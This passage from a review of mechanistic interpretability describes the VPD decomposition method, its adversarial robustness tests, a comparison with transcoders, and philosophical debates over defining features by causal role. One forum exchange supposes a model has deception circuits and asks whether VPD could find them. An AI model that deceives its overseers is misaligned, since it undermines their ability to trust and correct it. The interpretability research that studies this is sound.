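f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂).

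Researchers could then build up from single prompts to kinds of text, and eventually to the whole model.

Random masks are enough to expose a lookup table, but they test typical combinations of removals and can miss the worst ones. Suppose a model has 200 supposedly unneeded parts, of which 100 raise a word's logit by 0.1 each and 100 lower it by 0.1 each, so that together they have no effect. If we multiply each part by a random number between 0 and 1, the logit typically changes by about 0.4. If we remove only the 100 parts that lower the logit, it rises by 10, but random sampling would almost never find that combination.

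The earlier method of Bushnaq and colleagues used only random masks. When they trained decompositions of language models this way, they could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. VPD therefore adds an adversary, which adjusts the number r in each part's mask by gradient ascent to change the output as much as possible, instead of drawing it at random. Training then adjusts the parts and their importances to reduce this change. To save computation, the adversary keeps its values of r from one batch of text to the next and improves them in three steps on each batch.

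An unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test. In a model with superposition, inactive circuits still add a little noise, and the 200 parts could be such noise. An adversary that chose new removals for every text could always make the noise add up. In their evaluations, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same removals on every text in a batch, so it is more likely to expose systematic flaws than accidents of one text. They have no firm answer to how much robustness to require, but suggest considering which removals someone would want to make in practice.

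The other main addition is a penalty on parts that are needed often. If a part is needed at s positions in a batch, with an importance of 1 each time, the penalty is proportional to

s·log₂(1 + s).

Suppose one part combines two unrelated mechanisms, each needed at 100 different positions. The ordinary penalty on importance is 200 whether or not training separates them. The new penalty is about 1,530 for the combined part and 1,332 for two separate parts, so separating the mechanisms lowers it. The researchers had seen parts that seemed to serve two unrelated purposes, depending on the sign of the number they read.

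A single transformer also replaced the small networks that had predicted each importance separately. It sees the activations throughout the model, so it could drop one of two duplicates. Based on the listed settings, it has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

### How much of the model the parts reproduce

The researchers allowed 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these were needed at each position in a text. The table shows the model's prediction loss when the researchers kept different amounts of the decomposition.

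| What they kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss. The original had reached a loss of 2.94 after only 12 per cent of its training, even though 2.94 is numerically close to 2.71. Keeping only the needed parts therefore loses much of what the model learned later. Random masks give a better result because they leave the other parts partly in place, so those parts must contribute something collectively. Earlier work recovered 10 per cent when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, but comparing the two figures assumes that both models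 used their training with similar efficiency.

The adversary did far more damage. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model's predictions after different numbers of steps.

| Adversarial steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Assigning equal probability to each of the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts are therefore essential to the model's predictions. The adversary had to use the same removals on 128 texts, so noise in any one text is unlikely to explain the damage. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible, and they are unsure whether the present decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single inputs to be combined.

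They also repeated the decomposition from different random starts and matched each part with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions the parts read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole parts, which must match in both directions, it was 0.28. The runs match more closely than chance would predict, but they don't produce the same list of mechanisms. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

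### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a wide network that learns to imitate an MLP block using only a few active features at a time. A per-layer transcoder imitates one block, while the features of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks at once and measured the increase in loss. With the usual training objectives, VPD increased loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active units, under three ways of counting them.

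VPD is trained to match the model's output, while transcoders are usually trained to match activations, which favours VPD in this test. The researchers therefore also trained two versions of the transcoders to match the output. In one version, each transcoder received activations from the original model. In the other, it received activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders.

| Method | Increase in loss with clean inputs | Increase in loss with accumulated errors |
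|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | As low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on accumulated errors | 1.6–2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD loses its lead when the objectives match, and the best transcoders outperform it under the conditions used to train them. But these transcoders do much worse when those conditions change, which suggests that they learn to compensate for one another's errors instead of reproducing each block's computation. End-to-end autoencoders raised a similar concern because they could match the model's output while changing the intermediate activations.

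The comparison also covered feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. When the researchers allowed half to four times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly with the size of the dictionary.

In a second test, 57 per cent of features in a small dictionary of per-layer transcoders had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with only 2.7 per cent of subcomponents for VPD. The VPD figure is weak evidence against splitting, because subcomponents from different runs seldom resemble one another closely, so few could have two close matches. The steady number of subcomponents in use is stronger evidence.

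### Two senses of "active"

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a part can be active. In the first, the activations extend far along the direction that the part reads. They measure this as

a = ‖U‖·Vᵀφ,

where φ is the vector of activations, V is the direction the part reads and U is the direction it writes. In the second, the part is causally important, so removing it can change the output. The first depends only on what happens at one matrix, while the second depends on the rest of the network.

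One part of the matrix that produces queries in an attention layer shows the difference. Each position produces a query, each position it can look back to produces a key, and the position takes in more information from those whose keys match its query. The part responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but is usually important only after words such as "it" and "there", as in "it is" or "there is". In "she is", it responds just as strongly to the verb but usually has no importance.

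Two parts of the key matrix explain this. One responds to "it", and the other to "there", "here" and, less reliably, "it". If none of these words appears earlier in the text, the query has little to match and barely affects attention. A verb also sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

A representation can therefore go unused on an input even though a part reads it. If a feature is whatever a mechanism reads, the linking verb in "she is" counts as a feature, because the same mechanism uses it in other sentences. If a feature must also affect the output on the given input, the linking verb counts in "it is" but not in "she is". Bushnaq and colleagues expect any network with superposition to have many readings that have no effect, because its reading directions overlap.

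Neither measure depends on which attention head performs the computation. Most query and key parts have some weight in every head of their layer. One such pair directs attention to recent words, and ablating its query part greatly reduced that attention in all the heads that had shown it. Treating each head as a unit would have split this mechanism across several heads.

### How the model predicts "her"

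After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To explain this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that could produce it. They kept the parts fixed and calculated new importances, first with random and adversarial masks, then by removing everything outside the chosen set.

| Test | Probability of "her" with 150 parts | Probability of "her" with 6 parts |
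|---|---|---|
| Keep only the chosen parts | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random masks on the others | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial masks on the others | 0.443 | Below 0.0005 |

The search with adversarial masks found the set of 150, and the simpler search found the set of six. The six parts form two routes: one carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer, and the other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. The first route also matters in the full model, where ablating the part that writes its result changes the top prediction to "his". The model also predicted "his" when the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six parts they had found for "The prince lost". They suggest that "his" may be the model's default when nothing contradicts it.

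Without the adversarial test, the six parts would look like a complete explanation. They give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, but only because the parts that support other words have been removed. A search that used only random masks chose 14 parts, which failed the adversarial test just as badly. Many circuit searches keep whatever is sufficient and delete the rest, so their explanations may be incomplete in the same way.

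The larger set isn't a complete explanation either, since it predicts "her" with certainty and the full model does not. The parts in the set are also not necessarily the ones that produced the prediction. A part that contributes little in an ordinary run can be included because its absence would matter under some unusual combination of removals. The researchers traced only the main routes and did not try to explain all 150 parts.

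Bushnaq and colleagues used gradients to measure the links between parts. Each link is a number for how strongly one part influenced another on this prompt. It doesn't specify how to calculate the second part from the first, so the graph can't be used to compute the model's output. The gradients can also underestimate an influence when attention is already almost entirely on one word. Bushnaq and colleagues regard a full computational graph as future work.

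### Editing one part by hand

If a part has a specific role, changing it should have a specific effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but barely respond to the same character elsewhere. They kept the direction that one of these parts reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

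They compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. They trained LoRA to produce the same change with as little effect as possible on other predictions. With ten examples, LoRA disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

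Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents the edit as evidence that VPD finds real computational machinery. The edit supports the claim that this part recognises emoticons, because the researchers predicted the change from what the part reads and made it without training. But they chose the example because it looked promising. They also used the part's importance to decide which tokens counted as targets, both for the LoRA training and for the measurements, so the test doesn't show whether the part recognises every emoticon.

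### Simplicity, grouping and circuits in constant use

VPD favours parts that have rank one and are rarely needed, but neither property guarantees that a part is simple to understand. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of how simple a part's computation is. They chose the frequency penalty largely because it worked. They justify its form by arguing that frequently needed parts require more precise weights and so take longer to describe.

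The 2026 method forms larger mechanisms by grouping subcomponents that tend to be needed at the same position. It can therefore miss mechanisms whose parts work at different positions, such as a query at one word and the key it matches at another.

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten ways of grouping parts. On 20 decompositions of small networks, grouping parts that were needed together scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match with the known mechanisms and 0 is chance. Mayner had predicted that a method based on the gradients of the output would do better, but it scored −0.01. On 27 other decompositions with groups built in, the gradient method scored 0.36, and grouping parts that were needed together did no better than chance.

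Mayner then divided the parts of the 67-million-weight model into 1,024 groups. Groups based on joint importance reproduced the model's predictions better than groups from two gradient-based methods. Ablating the groups selected for a behaviour, such as choosing possessive pronouns, also damaged that behaviour more. However, it disturbed unrelated predictions more too, so some of the difference may come from removing more of the model.

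In the forum discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the method relies on each part being needed for only a few tokens, and that the circuits that matter most, such as those behind a model's deception, might be used much more often. An author replied that VPD can find parts that are in almost constant use. For example, the query and key parts that together direct attention to recent words are needed on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens, respectively. But the author conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position of every text.

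## Conceptual arguments: whether definition by causal role is circular

Researchers identify a feature by what it causes, whether they start from an algorithm, the sensitivity of later layers or the weights. Critics can call this circular in three senses. Researchers may put a variable into the analysis and then report it as a discovery. They may define a feature by its effects on later features, which are defined in the same way. Or they may use the computation to choose the features that are then supposed to explain it. Answering one of these objections does not necessarily answer the others.

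### Finding the variable one put in

Causal abstraction requires researchers to propose a variable, such as "the left pair matches", before they can find it. This doesn't make the method circular, because whether they find the variable depends on the network. When researchers looked for the identity of the first object in the equality network, for example, the best rotation did about as well as guessing.

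*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes falsifiability part of its definition of the field. Some hypotheses about networks don't meet this standard. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes a trivial causal model whose single hidden variable takes the input and computes the output in one step. Every network fits this model, so the fit is uninformative. The theorem on unrestricted maps proves that hypotheses with more variables can be almost as hard to falsify if the alignment map is flexible enough.

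A useful test must also be likely to fail when the network doesn't use the variable. Sutter and colleagues consider matching an algorithm under intervention necessary but not sufficient for a faithful feature. In their account, a feature has an input side, which determines its value on each input, and an output side, which determines its effect. Each side of a parasite feature comes from a different, unrelated direction, but the feature still passes the swap test.

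Sutter and colleagues also ran a test that can expose a parasitic link. Their maps place each candidate feature in a two-dimensional space, so they moved prompts to points throughout that space and recorded how the output changed. For subject number, a genuine feature, the unaltered prompts already lay in the matching regions, with plural subjects where the output favors plural verbs. For the parasitic link between gender and verb number, masculine and feminine prompts lay apart along one diagonal while the output changed along the other, so the ordinary difference between the genders never moved a prompt into the region of plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues treat perpendicular directions as one sign that two things are unrelated, and they have no general definition of "unrelated" for a deep network. Still, the test gave different results for a variable the model uses and one it almost certainly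 doesn't, which a circular procedure could not do.

### Effects on later features

Suppose F1 counts as a feature because it changes F2, and F2 counts because it changes F3. If this chain went on forever or returned to F1, nobody could work out whether F1 was a feature. In a network with a fixed number of layers, the chain ends at the output, such as a price or a set of word probabilities, which researchers can read without first dividing it into features. The Local Interaction Basis relies on this by starting at the last layer and working backward. Researchers can also skip the intermediate steps and judge every feature by its effect on the output, as in most swap tests.

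However, the output alone leaves much about a network's features undetermined. Effects that cancel each other out don't appear in the output, and end-to-end autoencoders could match it through abnormal intermediate states. To account for the intermediate steps without circularity, one can define all the features at once.

Scientists often introduce several new terms together and explain each one partly through the others. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), the philosopher David Lewis explained how to define such terms without circularity. He would write the whole theory as one sentence, replace the new terms with variables, and let the terms name whatever makes the sentence true. He later compared this to a detective who describes what X, Y and Z did together and then looks for three people who fit.

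Take a ticket network with two layers. The first holds a, the number of tickets, and b, the day. The second holds c = 3·a and d = b, and the price is c. A theory of this network might be:

T(F1, F2): the number of tickets changes F1, F1 changes F2, and F2 changes the price.

Each feature's description mentions the other. Lewis's schema removes the names:

(F1, F2) = the only pair (x1, x2) for which T(x1, x2) is true.

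The right-hand side contains only terms we already understood, namely the number of tickets, the price and "changes", which we can test by intervention. Of the four activations, only the pair (a, c) fits. (b, d) fails because the number of tickets doesn't change b, and d doesn't change the price. (c, a) fails because a later activation can't change an earlier one.

Geiger and colleagues assign content to the variables of a causal model in a similar way. They assume that the inputs and outputs already stand for something, such as facial expressions and the answer "same", and derive the content of the variables in between from their place in the algorithm. They set aside the separate problem of how the inputs acquire their content.

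Redundancy creates a difficulty for Lewis's schema, which requires exactly one pair to fit. If another activation duplicates a and also helps to set c, two pairs may fit. Researchers can group the duplicates, as in causal abstraction, but they then have to decide what kinds of things may fill a role, which the theory T doesn't specify.

### Newman's objection

This decision matters because of an objection the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, a view that *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) places at the start of structural realism. Newman replied that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. In mathematics, a relation is just a list of ordered pairs. Given enough objects, one can write a list with any structure, so from the claim that some relation with that structure exists,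 we learn only how many objects there are.

We can reproduce the problem in the ticket network by replacing "changes" in T with an unspecified relation R. The pair (b, d) then fits as well as (a, c) does, because R could be the list (tickets, b), (b, d), (d, price), and the day would be a feature. Requiring R to be actual causation rules this out, because intervening on d doesn't change the price.

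Definitions by causal role therefore avoid Newman's objection in its original form, but researchers regain the same freedom if they may choose the units. With unrestricted alignment maps, they can leave the causal relations fixed and redefine the variables until the required pattern appears. Under the theorem's conditions, the match then depends on little more than the network's answers and its size.

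Lewis later answered arguments of this kind by allowing only natural properties and relations. Geiger and colleagues consider a similar restriction for networks, but note that it would need some basis other than control, because even contrived maps provide control. They also compare the theorem with proofs that any agent with a certain behavior must have a certain internal structure. These proofs show that the structure exists under some mapping, but don't restrict the mapping. Defining features jointly therefore removes the circularity, but doesn't pick out particular features unless we also restrict the candidates.

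### Explaining a computation by its own parts

In a play by Molière, a character explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Explanations that cite features can be just as empty. If a researcher defines F as whatever makes a model write "her", citing F can't explain why the model writes "her".

*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives a less obvious example. Suppose someone asks how a network recognises Arabic and is told that it has an Arabic feature. They learn what form the information takes in the network, but most of the explanation is still to come. An Arabic feature might detect only the letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also respond to grammar. To find out which, we need to know how the network computes the feature.

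The reply to the charge of circularity is that something defined by one effect can have properties that its definition doesn't include. A detective who knows X only as the person who hired Y may still find out where X lives and use that to solve another crime. Likewise, the causal variables that Huang and colleagues used helped predict whether a model would answer unfamiliar questions correctly. The variables' definitions didn't entail those predictions, which could have been wrong.

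Geiger and colleagues suggest that simple algorithms may be a good guide to new cases because both people and neural networks tend to learn solutions with short descriptions. This is an empirical claim about learning, so it can justify a preference for simple algorithms without assuming that a particular network implements one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect explanation with compression, but note that a zip file is shorter than the original without being easier to understand. They call an explanation faithful if it gives the same output as the network and its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. An exact copy of the network would pass this test but explain nothing, so an explanation must also be simpler than the network in a way that people can follow.

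### Grouping states by what follows from them

We can also write a definition that names no features in advance. Call two states of a layer equivalent if all later computation treats them alike:

s ~ s′ if D(s, c) = D(s′, c) for every context c.

Here D is the result of the later computation, and c is anything else that affects it, such as the network's states at other words. Physicists use a similar definition in computational mechanics, a theory of patterns in processes that James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989. Two histories of a process belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Suppose a machine always prints 0 after a 1 and prints either digit with equal probability after a 0. It has infinitely many possible histories but only two causal states, because the probabilities of what it prints next depend only on the last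 digit.

Suppose a layer has two activations and four possible states, and the later layers compute the readout y = |h1 − h2| + 0.1·h1.

| State | h1, h2 | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0, 1 | 1 |
| D | 1, 0 | 1.1 |

If equivalent states must have exactly the same readout, each state is in its own class. If we ignore differences of up to 0.2, we get two classes, {A, B} and {C, D}. With a tolerance of 1.2, all four states are equivalent. Some tolerances don't give consistent classes. At 0.95, for example, A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. Researchers have to choose a tolerance, because two different states of a real network seldom produce exactly the same output.

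The classes don't correspond to directions either. A and B are at opposite corners of a square, and C and D are at the other two. Along any direction, the average position of A and B is the same as that of C and D, so no cut-off can separate the two classes. This fits the philosopher Nicholas Shea's suggestion, which Geiger and colleagues discuss, that the vehicles of content in a network may be sets of points in activation space.

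Grouping states in this way handles redundancy well. In the ticket network with a duplicate count, h3, the states (h1, h3) = (2, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all give 6 euros and belong to one class, so nobody has to decide which copy is the feature. Orders that differ only in the day also fall into one class, so the description leaves out the unused day.

But the definition doesn't divide a state into parts. In the colour-and-shape example, if the output differs for each kind of object, the definition gives four classes whether later layers read colour and shape separately or together. The classes show which differences matter, but not whether the network has a feature for red or one for red squares.

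### Use and usability

Every definition by effect excludes the day in the ticket network, and philosophers disagree about whether a theory of representation should exclude it too. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

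The possibility of error matters because researchers want to explain mistakes as well as successes. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the error by saying BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation requires an internal state that can represent the wrong part of speech. A correlation between activations and parts of speech, whether weak or strong, doesn't by itself make any particular state mistaken.

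Geiger and colleagues apply the criteria to the equality task. If both faces in the second pair are smiling and a researcher intervenes to set the variable for that pair to "different", the variable is wrong, and the final answer will normally be wrong too. Errors that occur without an intervention are harder to classify. Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm except for one mismatched pair, which it treats as a match. We could say that it misrepresents the pair, or we could write a new algorithm that includes this exception, in which case the network makes no internal error. We can call it misrepresentation only if we have a reason to prefer the simpler, less accurate algorithm. The charge of circularity also applies here, because a researcher who adds an exception after every failed test will never have to give up a hypothesis.

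*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) has no separate condition for error. On this account, a state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to it, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. Someone who navigates with the map does nothing related to the ink, so the map represents only the streets. Yetman presents these conditions as jointly sufficient but takes no position on whether they are necessary. The day in the ticket network fails them, but it may still represent something, because the conditions may not be necessary.

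*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways researchers use the word "representation". Some apply it to any internal state that carries information, some require the information to be useful or in a usable format, and others require the system to use it. The paper doesn't rank these concepts, because each suits different research. The day is in a usable format, since the next layer could read it with a single nonzero weight.

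The best argument for counting usable information is that a system can learn to use it later. Baker and colleagues describe someone who memorises a foreign phrase by its sound. The memory has little effect on how they respond to the language until they learn what the phrase means. Engineers who adapt a model to a new task also need the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original model used it. If they retrained the ticket network to add a surcharge after the 24th, the later weights could change while h2 stayed the same. They could not have learned from a list of the features in current use that the day was available.

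The difficulty is saying who could use the information. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but a simple linear reader can't extract it, while the rest of the brain can. Similarly, only someone with the key can read an encrypted file. Unless we specify a reader, "usable" may mean no more than "present". An outside reader may also use a state for something unrelated to its role in the system, as when a security system identifies people by their brain activity. Likewise, an auditor's interest in reading the day from the ticket network doesn't make h2 part of how the network computes the price.

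Even actual use depends on what counts as the user. If the user is the whole network, only effects on the output matter, so two readings of the day whose effects cancel don't amount to use. If the user is the next layer, each reading counts as use. Researchers could therefore agree on the result of every intervention and still disagree about whether the network uses the day. They can settle this by specifying which user they mean.

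### Whether a network has one set of units

Specifying the user still doesn't guarantee a single correct list of features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks that generalise contain explanations of their own behaviour, which form during training and which researchers can extract. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. But they think the best explanation depends on people's existing concepts and purposes. Someone who wants only rough control over a model needs less precision than someone who wants to guarantee its safety. So even if a network contains only one explanation of its behaviour, people may have good reasons to describe that explanation in different units.

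*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* is more sceptical. It doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts for networks to represent. "Dog", for example, may seem simple, but it could also be a compound of many breeds. Borrowing from Wittgenstein, the essay identifies a feature's meaning with its use in the network, which may vary between circuits. In small Pythia models, its author found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence. But across the whole dataset, the texts that most strongly activated many of these features suggested more specific roles.

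The essay also suggests that circuits may be more fundamental than features. AlphaZero, a chess program, may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. The program must record the choice somewhere, but it may have no internal state that represents the reasons for it. A complete list of its features could then leave out how it chose the move.

Even a network with a simple, explicit computation has more than one exact description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that changing the basis of a circuit's variables and adjusting the functions to match gives another circuit that is just as faithful. In the original ticket network, the price is 3·h1. If we define u = h1 + h2 and w = h2, the price is 3·u − 3·w. Both descriptions give the same price for every order, and every change to the activations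 has the same effect under both.

In the new description, increasing u by one while keeping w fixed always raises the price by 3 euros, so "tickets plus day", which had failed as a feature, looks like a working part. Most people would still choose h1 and h2, because the price then depends on one variable instead of two. No intervention on the network can justify this preference for the simpler description. Both descriptions group the orders by the number of tickets and differ only in how they divide each state into parts.
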